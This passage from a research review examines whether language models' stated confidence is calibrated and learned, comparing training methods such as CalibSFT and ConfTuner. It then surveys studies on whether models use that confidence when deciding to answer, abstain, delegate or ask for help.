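The remedy is a round of supervised training, called CalibSFT, before the reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues sample 50 responses per question and give each a target halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own outcome. If the model solves a question 30% of the time, a correct response gets 0.65 and a wrong one 0.15. They then draw the same number of examples for every target value, so that low targets are as common as high ones. For wrong responses, they train the model only on the confidence, not on the reasoning or answer. This solves the problem Cacioli's filter was meant to solve, without discarding the low-confidence examples.

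The table shows Qwen3-8B's average results on eight maths benchmarks and eight benchmarks on other subjects. The model was trained on maths, and the reinforcement learning used the same reward as Guo and colleagues.

| Training | ECE, maths | AUROC, maths | ECE, other | AUROC, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
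| CalibSFT, then reinforcement learning | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

With four other reinforcement learning methods, the combination also had better average ECE and AUROC than the methods alone. Reinforcement learning alone still raised the AUROC from 0.719 to 0.824 on the benchmarks, so the starting habit seems to limit the gain rather than prevent it. Wang and colleagues stress that reinforcement learning alone lowers the calibration error without improving the ranking, but they are describing what they saw during training.

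CalibSFT alone made the ranking worse outside maths. That raises the question of which signal trained confidence follows on new topics.

The mathematical part of this work concerns only wording, describing how probability moves from one number to another while the network's activations stay fixed. The experiments don't isolate that step, though. CalibSFT broadens the range of numbers the model writes, but it also trains the whole network on 34,900 graded examples, which could teach it something new about which problems it fails. Wang and colleagues measured only outputs, so their results fit either explanation.

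### Telling an old signal from a new one

Researchers could test this by collecting a set of answers from the model before training, then having the model rate its confidence in those same answers before and after training. At each stage, they would also train a new probe on the model's activations, using the same graded examples and trying every layer. If training only improved how the model puts the signal into words, the accuracy of its stated confidence would rise towards the first probe's score, and the second probe would do no better than the first. If the second probe clearly beat the first, the activations would have gained information, or at least information that a simple probe can extract.

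Cacioli's best probe on Gemma before this training scored 0.837, and the model's verbal reports after training scored 0.774, so the reports didn't require a new signal. But he didn't probe the trained model, so training may still have changed the signal. The model's answers also changed between the two measurements.

A control experiment by Li and colleagues comes closest to testing this. They froze the original Llama model and trained only a linear classifier on its last-layer activations, starting from a copy of the model's output layer. The classifier could therefore use only information already in those activations. They compared its AUROC with that of ConfTuner, which trains layers throughout the network.

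| Test questions | Frozen network, new classifier | ConfTuner |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (used for training) | 0.736 | 0.738 |
| TriviaQA | 0.687 | 0.682 |
| StrategyQA | 0.642 | 0.675 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.652 | 0.701 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.563 | 0.574 |

On the two sets of factual questions, HotpotQA and TriviaQA, training the whole network added nothing over training a classifier on its last layer. The information was already in that layer, and the model needed only a better way to turn it into a number. This is good evidence that training changes only how the model expresses the signal, though the classifier learned from graded answers, so the untrained model may never have used that information.

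ConfTuner did better on maths and on StrategyQA, whose questions need several unstated steps of reasoning. Li and colleagues suggest that training the network lets it preserve confidence information that would otherwise be missing from the last layer. That could still be translation, if the information was present in earlier layers and faded before the last. Cacioli's probes on Gemma make this plausible, since the score at the last answer token was 0.837 in the middle layer and 0.805 in the last. Training could also have created a new signal. Li and colleagues didn't probe the middle layers. ConfTuner also slightly changed the model's answers, so the two columns don't rate exactly the same answers.

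## What does a model learn when it is trained to predict its own accuracy?

When training makes a model's confidence more accurate, that confidence might track the model's chance of being right, or something that usually accompanies being right. Yax and colleagues trained ten open-weight models to predict their own accuracy, then checked which of two quantities the predictions followed.

The researchers used multiple-choice questions that a model answers in a single pass, without reasoning, so the probabilities it assigns to the options fully describe its answer. Accuracy on a question is the probability the model assigns to the correct option. Output consistency is how concentrated the probabilities are, whichever option they favour. The five datasets were MedMCQA (medicine) and four-option and ten-option versions of both MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) and a set of arithmetic problems that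 the researchers generated.

The researchers held out whole topics for testing. On MMLU-Pro, the models trained on 11 subjects, such as law and physics, and were tested on computer science, history and philosophy. On arithmetic, they were tested on multiplication by a one-digit number. The researchers searched 10,000 possible splits for one that kept each model's accuracy similar on training and test questions.

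Before training, each model wrote an estimate of how likely it was to get a question right, without answering first. These estimates had almost no correlation with accuracy (r = 0.04). The researchers then added a small set of trainable weights (LoRA) to each network and a probe on its last layer, and trained both to output the probability that the original model would give the correct option. On held-out topics, this trained confidence correlated with accuracy at 0.73, and the improvement appeared in every model on every dataset.

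The 0.04 comes from a number the model wrote and the 0.73 from a probe's output, so the rise doesn't show how much training improved the model's ability to state its confidence in words. A probe on the network before this training might already have done much better than 0.04. Training also left the networks unable to answer questions, so a user would have to run the original model for the answer and the trained copy for the confidence.

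### Why confident errors get high confidence

On the held-out medical topics, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence formed a U shape when plotted against accuracy. Confidence was high where accuracy was high, lower in the middle, and high again on many questions where accuracy was near zero. On these questions, the model reliably chose the same wrong option. Confidence rose almost linearly with output consistency. Its correlation was 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy.

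The earlier example, in which the model gave one answer a probability of 0.97, shows why the U appears. Consistency was 0.88 whether or not that answer was correct, but accuracy is 0.97 if it was correct and 0.01 if it wasn't. If a model spreads its probability evenly, accuracy is 0.25 and consistency is 0. Confidence that rises with consistency is therefore high at both ends of the accuracy scale and lowest near 0.25. This model's confidence also never fell below 25%, although its true accuracy was lower than that on many questions.

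A stronger correlation with consistency than with accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that the model learned the wrong thing. We would expect it from a network that has learned everything it can from consistency and has little other information about whether its answers are correct. Suppose a model puts 0.97 on one option in each of 100 questions. That option is correct in 80 of them, and in the other 20 the model puts 0.01 on the correct option. If nothing in the network separates the 80 from the 20, the prediction with the lowest squared error is the average accuracy, 0.8 × 0.97 + 0.2 × 0.01, or about 0.78, for all 100. That confidence is well calibrated across the 100 questions but far too high for the 20 errors.

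Arithmetic showed the opposite pattern. On held-out multiplication problems with four options, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. To compare the two patterns across models, Yax and colleagues calculated Δr, the correlation with accuracy minus the correlation with consistency. Δr is negative when confidence follows consistency more closely. It averaged −0.12 on science and medicine and +0.27 on arithmetic.

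### Near and far from the training questions

The researchers suspected that the difference came from how similar the test questions were to the training questions. One-digit multiplication lies between problems the arithmetic models had trained on, such as one-digit addition and two-digit multiplication, whereas ophthalmology is a separate subject from surgery or psychiatry. They therefore tested every trained model on all five datasets. They also repeated the training with the probe halfway through the network, and the right-hand column shows those results.

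| Trained on | Tested on | Δr, probe at the end | Δr, probe in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science or medicine | Held-out topics of the same dataset | −0.12 | −0.13 |
| Arithmetic | Held-out topic of the same dataset | +0.27 | +0.02 |
| Arithmetic | Science and medicine | −0.14 | −0.07 |
| Science or medicine | All five datasets | −0.13 | −0.13 |

When models were trained on arithmetic, their confidence followed accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on other subjects. When they were trained on science or medicine, it followed consistency on every subject, including arithmetic. So confidence follows accuracy only when the model has trained on very similar questions.

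The researchers also measured how far each test question was from the training data. They used an embedding model, which turns text into vectors so that similar texts lie close together, and took the average distance to the 100 nearest training questions. For each test question, they then subtracted the gap between confidence and consistency from the gap between confidence and accuracy. A positive difference means that confidence is closer to consistency than to accuracy. For example, a confident error with accuracy 0.01, consistency 0.88 and confidence 0.80 gives 0.79 − 0.08 = 0.71. The difference tended to be larger for questions farther from the training data (r = 0.49).

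This is weaker support than the cross-dataset test. Of the 38,581 test questions, 24,000 were arithmetic, so much of the trend could come from arithmetic questions being close to arithmetic training and far from everything else. The researchers also averaged accuracy, consistency and confidence over all ten models before calculating the gaps, so the results don't show how individual models behaved. The gaps also depend on scale. On a question with an even spread, a model that relies entirely on consistency should predict 0.25, which equals its accuracy, so the measure would count the model as following accuracy on that question.

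### Two signals that appear at different times

On every dataset, the correlation between confidence and consistency peaked early in training and then stayed stable. On science and medicine, the models later predicted their accuracy on the training questions almost perfectly, but their confidence on the held-out topics still followed consistency. They seem to have memorised how they did on particular questions. On arithmetic, confidence started to follow accuracy very soon after training began, on both training and test questions.

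Yax and colleagues moved the probe to the middle of the network to address possible leakage. The network computes its option probabilities directly from the last layer's activations, so a probe there might pick up consistency only because it is about to become the output. With the probe in the middle, confidence still followed consistency on science and medicine, so leakage at the last layer can't be the whole explanation. Overall performance fell, with an average correlation with accuracy of 0.55, and the advantage for accuracy almost disappeared on arithmetic. The researchers suggest that following accuracy needs information from later layers. However, they retrained the weights for the new probe, so the experiment shows that half of the network can learn to estimate consistency, but not that it could already do so before this training.

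*Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence that the signal exists without such training, because the researchers left the language models unchanged. They trained linear probes to predict, from one set of activations, whether a question's semantic entropy (the spread in meaning of ten sampled answers) would be high. The probes worked on activations recorded before the model had written anything, though slightly less well than on those recorded after the answer. When the researchers added a passage containing the answer to the prompt, Llama-2-7B's accuracy on trivia rose from 26% to 78%, and the probe's estimate of semantic entropy fell, although the probe had never been trained on prompts with passages.

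### First-person and third-person knowledge

Yax and colleagues describe following consistency as a form of first-person metacognition, in which the model uses a property of its own state. This signal is available on any subject because every question produces some spread of probabilities. They compare following accuracy to third-person knowledge. A model trained on its own results learns how well it does on certain topics, as an outside observer could from the same record, but this knowledge doesn't carry over to unrelated topics.

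The third-person account fits the science and medicine results well, but it doesn't fully explain the arithmetic results. All 12,000 test questions in each arithmetic dataset were one-digit multiplications, so a record of success by topic would give them all about the same confidence. The size of the other number, which ranged from two digits to five, would add some variation. But the model couldn't easily use topic or number size to recognize that its preferred option on a particular question is wrong, which it must do often to reach a correlation of 0.99. An easy visual clue is unlikely, because the researchers shuffled the options and, in all but the shortest results, the wrong options had the same first and last digits as the right one.

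Training may instead have improved the network's arithmetic. The target for each question was the probability that the original model gave the correct option, which carries information about which option is correct. After 108,000 such examples, the trained copy might be able to work out the answer and predict that the original would get it wrong. Its predictions would then depend more on knowledge of arithmetic than on knowledge of the original model. The researchers didn't test this, and it would be hard to test by asking the copy arithmetic questions, because it can no longer answer them. Training a second probe to read out the correct option from the copy's activations could settle it.

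The arithmetic result shows that a network can sometimes learn to flag confident errors, at least on questions close to its training. Yax and colleagues doubt that this ability extends to new subjects. They also argue informally that no finite system can fully describe the limits of its own knowledge, because the description would take up capacity and would have to cover itself. At most, this argument rules out perfect self-knowledge, which a model doesn't need to flag many of its confident errors.

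Work on factual errors supports their doubt more directly. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates errors that come from the same recall process as true facts from errors detached from the input. On the first type, existing detection methods reached AUROCs of only about 0.48 to 0.69 in a LLaMA model. We would expect this if activations mainly record that the model has recalled something, not whether it is true.

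### Is reading your own consistency privileged access?

By the test that Song and colleagues propose, the trained copy has no privileged access to the original model's consistency, although calling consistency "first-person" suggests that the model has some advantage in knowing it. The copy fails the test because anyone running the original model can compute the exact consistency from a single pass, while the copy needs a pass and extra weights to produce only an estimate.

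The copy might still have an advantage over an outsider who would have to sample many answers to estimate their spread. But anyone who can read the activations can avoid that sampling by using a probe like those of Kossen and colleagues.

Yax and colleagues didn't compare the model with a second model that sees only the question, which would be a harder test. A question obscure enough to spread one model's probabilities will often spread another's, so the second model might learn to predict the first one's consistency from the question alone. Other researchers have made this comparison for correctness and found that, on ordinary sets of questions, models predict themselves little or no better than their peers do. The same comparison for consistency would show how much of the "first-person" signal is specific to the model. A model that did better than its peers might do so by partly working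 out its answer and noting how settled that answer is. Singh and colleagues argue that self-simulation of this kind can count as privileged access without the model having to represent its own states as such.

Yax and colleagues also point to a parallel with people. A 2021 study by Caziot and Mamassian found that people's confidence in perceptual judgements follows their self-consistency more closely than their accuracy. In that study, however, self-consistency meant the chance of giving the same answer again. The parallel also doesn't show that either people or models reach their confidence through introspection.

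### What carries over to new topics

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues trained models to estimate P(IK), the probability that they knew the answer to a question, and examined how well this skill transferred to new tasks. It transferred better in larger models and with broader training. For the largest model, adding story completion, arithmetic and Python programming to the trivia questions used in training raised AUROC from 0.687 to 0.881 on Python problems and from 0.624 to 0.752 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that was in neither training mix.

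P(IK) also responded to information that the training had never included. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, it rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame. On maths problems, helpful hints raised P(IK), irrelevant ones lowered it, and misleading ones partly fooled the model. P(IK) wouldn't change like this if the model had learned only its success rate by topic, so it must depend on some more general signal. That signal could plausibly be consistency, since an article containing the answer should concentrate the model's probabilities on it. Kadavath and colleagues didn't compare P(IK) with consistency, so their results fit Yax and colleagues' account but don't confirm it.

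In 2024, Kossen and colleagues compared probes trained to predict how much a model's answers to the same question vary with probes trained to predict whether an answer is correct. The two did about equally well on tasks similar to the training data, but on tasks left out of training, the probes trained on variation were better at detecting wrong answers, by 2 to 11 AUROC points depending on the model. Kossen and colleagues suggest that correctness probes may learn cues tied to one dataset, such as which subjects the model is good at, which is close to what Yax and colleagues later called third-person knowledge.

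The signal that transfers to new datasets may need hardly any training to read. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) found that probes on hidden states lost 0.299 AUROC when applied to a new dataset. A score based on how widely certain attention heads spread their attention needed no training, and it did as well as a probe fitted to that score on another dataset (a difference of 0.001). Attention spread over a text is different from probability spread over answers, but researchers know in advance that a wider spread of either suggests an error.

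Yax and colleagues studied small models, mostly with 3 to 9 billion parameters and weights stored at 4 bits each. They never trained a model to state its confidence in words. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) did this with GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, and their models answered questions about as accurately as before. On new questions from the training subjects, GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC rose by 0.17 and its ECE fell by 0.57. Across medical questions, legal questions and common misconceptions, which were not in the training, AUROC rose by only 0.05 and ECE fell by 0.03. On the misconceptions alone, calibration got worse, as ECE rose from 0.10 to 0.18.

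The study's training targets can't show whether a larger model would learn to recognise its confident errors, because a question the model always gets wrong in the same way gets the same high target as one it always gets right. To set the targets, the study sampled several answers to each question, measured how often they agreed, and replaced each level of agreement with the share of answers that were right at that level. When the model was trained on agreement itself, ranking was about as good, but expected calibration error was 0.27 higher. So in this setup the ranking came from consistency, and correctness mainly set the scale of the confidence scores.

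Another result from Steyvers and colleagues is some evidence against the idea that a trained model simply reads off its own consistency. They also trained models to say which of two questions they were more likely to get right. This didn't improve the models' confidence ratings, and training on ratings didn't improve the comparisons. If both tasks relied on one signal that was readily available to the model, training on one should have helped with the other. Training on both together improved the ratings on new subjects by a further 0.03 AUROC in each model, but it made Llama's comparisons worse.

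## Do models act on the confidence they state?

A user who reads "60%" can decide how far to trust the answer. Sometimes the model has to make that decision itself, by answering, abstaining or passing the question to a tool or another model. Whether it should answer at 60% depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs k points and abstaining earns nothing. A model with a chance c of being right can expect an answer to earn

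c − (1 − c)k = c(1 + k) − k

If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses k points, and abstaining scores 0, a model with confidence c gains points on average by answering only if c is greater than k/(1 + k). If k is 1, the threshold is 0.5, and a model that is 60% sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering. If k is 9, the threshold is 0.9, and the same model loses 3 points on average by answering, so it should abstain.

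A model that states 60% confidence can go wrong in two ways. Its confidence may be inaccurate. If only 30% of the answers it gives at that confidence are right, it loses 0.4 points per answer on average, even when k, the penalty for a wrong answer, is 1. The model may also be well calibrated but still answer when k is 9, which is too high a penalty to justify answering at 60% confidence. Better calibration would fix only the first problem.

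### Penalties that hardly matter

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested ten models on this decision using their RiskEval method. The models included GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, and DeepSeek-V3.2 with and without written reasoning. The prompt gave the scoring rule, with a penalty between 0.1 and 100 points for a wrong answer, and asked for an answer and a numerical confidence. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard expert questions; GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions; and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

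The models hardly changed how often they abstained as the penalty for wrong answers rose. They still answered almost every question at a penalty of 100, where answering is worthwhile only if confidence is above 0.99. Their stated confidence also stayed level, as it should, since the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right. Telling the models to use this confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

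The researchers then applied the rule themselves, using the confidence each model had stated. The table gives six of the ten results on HLE, averaged over penalties of 10 points or more. Each score is the average number of points per question divided by 1 + k, so that scores under different penalties can be compared. A model that always abstains scores 0.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Score, model's own decisions | Score, rule applied to stated confidence |
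|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 0.51 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.67 | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 0.76 | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.91 | −0.853 | −0.169 |
| Qwen3-Next, with reasoning | 0.94 | −0.790 | −0.369 |

The rule raised every model's score, by 0.31 to 0.69. Compared with always abstaining, it removed 40% to 99% of the loss. It used only the penalty in the prompt and the confidence the model had stated, so the models had already reported enough information to avoid this part of the loss. They incurred it because their decisions did not make good use of that information.

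An overconfident model can act consistently with its stated confidence and still lose many points. Even with the rule in place, all ten models scored below 0 on HLE, because they often stated enough confidence to clear the threshold on questions they got wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash's own decisions agreed with the rule most often, on 62% of questions. But it answered nearly every question, so its decisions matched the rule mainly when its stated confidence was very high. Its calibration error was 0.73.

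The gain is also weak evidence that stated confidence distinguishes one question from another. The rule's threshold is at least 0.91 and GPT-5-nano's average confidence is 0.51, so the model abstains on nearly every question. Never letting it answer would have scored slightly better, without using confidence ratings at all. On GPQA, where the models were right more often, the rule brought only four of them to a score of 0 or above at high penalties, and the best score was 0.007.

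The prompt may also have discouraged abstention. Both versions instructed models to provide their best answer, including the one that told them to use their confidence. Both also asked for the answer before the confidence, so a model that followed this order without reasoning first had already given its answer when it wrote the confidence it was supposed to use.

### Inviting a model to abstain

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) separates the effect of the wording from the effect of the stakes, using a scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues had proposed. A right answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t, so a model should answer only if its chance of being right is greater than t. The decision is the same as before, with t = 0.9 corresponding to k = 9. Moon tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each at three stages of post-training, on short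 factual questions.

At a threshold t of 0.75, the 12 versions abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only their answer or "I abstain", the rate rose to 91%. Raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 should make a model abstain more, but it lowered abstention by 0.8 points with the extra line and by 5.5 points without it.

Other changes in wording also affected abstention more than the threshold did. With t fixed at 0.75, the models abstained on 9% of questions when the prompt asked for a brief reply, 24% when it expressed the rule as penalty points, and 55% when it allowed abstaining but mentioned no threshold.

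A model that follows the rule, and whose beliefs stay the same, can't decline a question at one threshold and answer it at a higher one. In the original format the models did this on 13.5% of questions on average, and one version did it on 40%. The extra line made their decisions much more consistent, but only because they abstained on nearly everything. Abstaining that often could follow the rule if a model thought almost all its answers were less than 50% likely to be right. But when Moon recalibrated P(True) against graded answers, the estimates were high enough that the models should have answered 46% of the questions at a t of 0.5, and they answered 7%.

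The models might ignore the threshold because they have no usable estimate to compare with it. To test this, Moon supplied one. The prompt showed the model its own answer, stated the probability that it was correct, gave the rule and asked whether to submit the answer. If the stated probability is 70%, the model should submit at a threshold of 0.5 and withhold at 0.9. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following it exactly), the average was 0.037. Two of the models may have relied partly on their own opinion of the answer instead of the stated probability. Larger models did better, and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 0.46. But on ordinary questions, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased that model's abstention by only 3.4 points, so its ability to compare two numbers in the prompt didn't carry over to decisions about its own answers.

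Moon also applied the threshold outside the model, submitting an answer only when the recalibrated P(True) exceeded t. At t = 0.5, this clearly beat the "I abstain" format, though the recalibration used graded answers to the same kind of question. When Moon recalibrated on one trivia dataset and tested on another with more obscure questions, the external rule scored worse than always abstaining at t = 0.75. An external rule ensures that the threshold is applied, but it still needs a good estimate of the probability that the answer is correct.

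Training had mixed results. Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B to answer or abstain correctly at confidence thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. At 0.3, which it hadn't seen in training, it answered 17% of questions, fewer than the 31% it answered at the stricter 0.5. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, down to 5% at 0.75, but it answered 93% when Moon put "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question.

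### Games that don't ask for a confidence rating

These experiments ask a model to abstain, which its training may have discouraged, or to state a number, which it may have learned to do by imitation. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, drew instead on research with animals, which can't report their confidence but can opt out of a difficult trial. In the Delegate Game, a model tries to maximise the number of questions its team gets right by either answering each question or passing it to a teammate. The prompt includes an earlier round of questions, with feedback on the teammate's answers, so the model can estimate how good the teammate is.

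Before the game, Ackerman gave each model the same questions without a teammate. A model that can use its own confidence should delegate more of the questions it got wrong in this baseline test, but it could also do this by noticing which questions look hard. Ackerman therefore controlled for each question's subject, length, share of characters that aren't letters, and human difficulty ratings where they existed. For some models, the controls also included the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. Ackerman then measured the partial correlation between baseline correctness and the decision to answer, which is the correlation that remains after removing what these features explain.

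Many of the 17 models had a significant partial correlation between correctness and delegation on at least one of four question sets, but few had one on all four, and the highest was 0.3. Newer models generally did better. A model can be confidently wrong, so correctness is only a rough measure of confidence, and Ackerman also used the spread of the model's answer probabilities in the baseline test. This predicted delegation better, with a partial correlation of nearly 0.5 in the best model. The controls didn't include another model's results on the same questions, so some of the remaining correlation could reflect difficulty that any capable model would recognise.

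Ackerman suggests three reasons why models don't use the signal more:

- Training may have given them a reluctance to delegate. OpenAI's models were significantly biased towards answering in 15 of 16 tests.
- The signal may change with the prompt. When models chose to answer during the game, nearly 30% of their answers differed from those in the baseline test.
- Some models may not know how to use the signal. Claude Opus 4.1 offered explanations for its decisions that often contradicted one another.

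The models also relied on misleading cues. For example, several delegated questions with numerical answers more often, although they did better than average on those. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 made the team more accurate than its better member, by 5.4 points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the same work, describes a version without the teammate in which models could pass on a question. Models that had delegated too much or too little showed much the same tendency when passing, so misjudging the teammate's ability doesn't explain it.

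Ackerman's other experiment, the Second Chance Game, tests whether a model knows what it would answer. The model sees a question from the baseline test again and is told, truthfully or not, that its earlier answer was wrong. It must give a different answer without seeing the first one. Ackerman compared how often models changed their answers in this case with how often they did when told only that their response had been lost. Many models changed more often after being told they were wrong, but the best changed only about half as often as they should have. Only three models, all from OpenAI, had results on both sets of questions that no alternative strategy, such as choosing at random, could explain. Success at this game wasn't associated with success at delegating, so knowing whether an answer is reliable and knowing what the answer will be may be separate skills.

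### Keeping or withdrawing an answer

A model might find it easier to judge an answer it has already written. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) tested 20 models on 524 questions from six areas of psychology, such as attention and social reasoning. In five of these areas, the model then had to keep or withdraw each answer and say whether it would bet on it. The main measure is the share of wrong answers withdrawn minus the share of right answers withdrawn.

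Five models, four of them from Google's Gemini family, kept at least 95% of their answers, right or wrong, a profile Cacioli calls blanket confidence. DeepSeek R1 showed blanket withdrawal, withdrawing 91% to 99% of its answers even though nearly all were correct. Eight models were selective, with withdrawal rates at least 15 percentage points higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, at 39 points, though its gap ranged from 8 points in one area to 93 in another. The remaining six models fitted none of the three profiles overall.

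These categories are fragile, because Cacioli asked each question only once and moving the cut-offs by 5 points would reclassify nine or ten of the 20 models. A model's tendency to keep its answers may also reflect a response style more than any judgement about those answers. The correlation between accuracy and selectivity across models was 0.16, which is closer to no relationship than to the largely inverted rankings Cacioli describes.

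In the sixth area, models chose before answering whether to answer directly for full credit, take a hint for half credit or decline for a quarter. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 answered directly 98.6% of the time, and Cacioli concludes that they can judge an answer afterwards but don't regulate their behaviour beforehand. Sonnet's choices may have been sensible, though. Taking a hint scores at most half a point, so answering directly has a higher expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 0.5. Sonnet's average score was 0.91, so it got about nine in ten questions right. It should have declined the few it got wrong, but that is a much smaller mistake than the 98.6% suggests.

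### A sentence of doubt

The RiskEval prompt put the confidence after the answer, whereas Saxena and Upadhyay (2026), in *Nudgeability*, tested what happens when a statement of confidence comes before the model's decision. They stopped reasoning models just before the reasoning ended and inserted either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer". The model then continued and chose between answering and calling a tool for help. Everything before the inserted sentence was identical, so any difference in the choice must come from that sentence.

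Models do act on the confidence stated in their reasoning, some of them strongly. In all nine open models tested, on both sets of questions, statements of doubt led to more delegation than statements of confidence did. The median difference was 20.6 points. For two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, the difference was 53 to 70 points.

The sentences were unrelated to whether the model could solve the problem. A model with a good sense of its own ability could have ignored the doubt on problems it could solve and followed it on those it couldn't. Saxena and Upadhyay compared each changed decision with the model's result when it had no tool. In the median case, 42% of the changes were appropriate, only 2 points more than if the same number of changes had fallen on random problems. A model that always followed the sentence would also score no better than random, so the result shows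 that models failed to override false statements, but not that they have no self-knowledge.

Without an inserted sentence, the models delegated problems they would get wrong more often than problems they would get right in 17 of the 18 combinations, by a median of 5.6 points. The difference is small and could come from recognising hard problems. Even when the prompt offered free help from an expert who was always correct, models answered 19% to 96% of problems directly.

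### Asking for help at a certain loss

Models can also ask for help when they shouldn't. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on 2,291 multiple-choice questions and let them consult an expert whose accuracy was stated in the prompt. A right answer earned 1 point whether it came from the model or the expert, but consulting the expert deducted points. A model should ask when its confidence is lower than the expert's accuracy minus the deduction. If the expert is right 80% of the time and the deduction is 0.1 points, asking earns 0.7 points on average, so a model that is 60% sure should ask.

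At the highest waiting cost, 1.5 points, a model that asks the expert scores −0.5 or less even if the expert is correct, while a model that answers wrongly itself scores 0. Asking therefore loses points at any level of confidence, yet the seven models still asked on 20.8% to 94.1% of questions. Introducing a small waiting cost of 0.1 points made four of them ask 12 to 14 percentage points more often, although the rule implies they should ask 10 to 16 percentage points less often. The models also responded weakly to the expert's accuracy. With no waiting cost, raising that accuracy from 60% to 95% changed the asking rate by between −4.3 and +5.6 percentage points, while the rule implies a rise of 42 to 72 percentage points.

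Yet all seven models asked more often when they were less confident. With no penalty for waiting, they asked on 38% to 98% of the tenth of questions they were least confident about, and on 0% to 52% of the tenth they were most confident about. The researchers measured confidence in a separate prompt, from the probabilities of the answer options, so this relationship doesn't depend on what the models said about themselves.

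The models had trouble with the arithmetic. In a test without any questions to answer, they read the numbers in the prompt almost perfectly, though they sometimes misidentified their own stated accuracy, and they could nearly always tell which of two numbers was larger. But they chose the better action only 58.5% to 69% of the time. When the prompt included both expected scores, already calculated, this rose to 83% to 99.7%. However, giving three of the models the same information during real questions made their answers less accurate, by 5.6 to 35.6 points in one setting.

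The design probably made the task harder than in ordinary use. The researchers turned off the models' reasoning and read the decision from the first token, so the models could not write out a calculation first. In a broader test of 46 models with several response formats, 16 still clearly asked on more than half of the questions at the highest cost.

As in Moon's experiment, training improved the models' choices without making them follow the rule. It reduced the points lost to bad decisions by 59% to 87% on new questions with costs in the training range, but the models became less consistent across situations where asking had the same expected value. In a separate trivia test, an external rule that chose between the model's answer and the expert's added 0.18 to 0.27 points per question. The rule did just as well when the researchers replaced the model's confidence on each question with its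 overall accuracy, so the gain came from comparing the right quantities, and the confidence on particular questions added nothing measurable.

### Where the decision goes wrong

One explanation for these failures is that the model's stated confidence doesn't reflect its internal uncertainty. This fits the earlier finding that probes can outperform stated confidence, and it accounts for the loss that remained in RiskEval after the researchers applied the rule. On HLE, GPT-4.1-mini stated an average confidence of 0.91 with a calibration error of 0.84, so even decisions that followed its stated confidence would often be wrong. But inaccurate reports can't explain why Moon's models ignored the threshold when the prompt supplied the probability. Nor can they explain why models asked for help that was bound to lose them points, since no level of confidence would justify that.

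Another explanation is that the model's decision doesn't depend on the confidence it reports. In Moon's original format, the models were only about 6 points more likely to answer when their stated confidence was above the threshold than when it was below. RiskEval found a similar mismatch between the confidence models stated and what they did. But in both cases, the model may have made its decision before it wrote the number. Saxena and Upadhyay found that a statement of confidence can change a decision considerably when it comes first, so such statements do affect decisions in some cases. Asking for the confidence first might therefore help if the number is informative, but it would be risky with a model whose confidence is badly inflated, because the model would follow that number too.

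The third explanation, a trained habit of answering or asking, best fits the size of the wording effects. A single line in the prompt moved abstention by about 70 points, while a large change in the stakes moved it by less than 6. The habit also differs between model families. For example, some OpenAI models were reluctant to delegate, while DeepSeek R1 withdrew correct answers. Training could easily instil such a habit, because under ordinary right-or-wrong grading a guess never scores worse than an abstention. But none of these studies trained otherwise identical models with and without such grading, so the evidence that training caused the habit is indirect. "Habit" may also cover several different things, since some of the failures at consulting an expert look more like an inability to combine accuracy and cost than a preference for asking.

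### How confidence can matter while the stakes don't

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues changed whether Gemma abstained by steering its internal confidence, while in RiskEval abstention rates barely changed with the penalty. These results are compatible if confidence affects which questions a model declines but something else sets the cut-off. Suppose a model answers whenever its internal confidence is above 40%, whatever the prompt says about penalties. At 60% confidence, it answers when the penalty k is 1, which is the right choice, and when k is 9, which is the wrong one, so its abstention rate doesn't change with the penalty. But if researchers steer its confidence down to 30%, it abstains. A line inviting it to say "I abstain" might instead raise the cut-off to 90%, so that it abstains at 60% confidence however low the penalty.

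You et al. found that models asked for help more when they were unsure but hardly adjusted to the expert's accuracy or the cost. Ackerman's results also fit this pattern, since a model can delegate its less certain questions and still delegate far too few.

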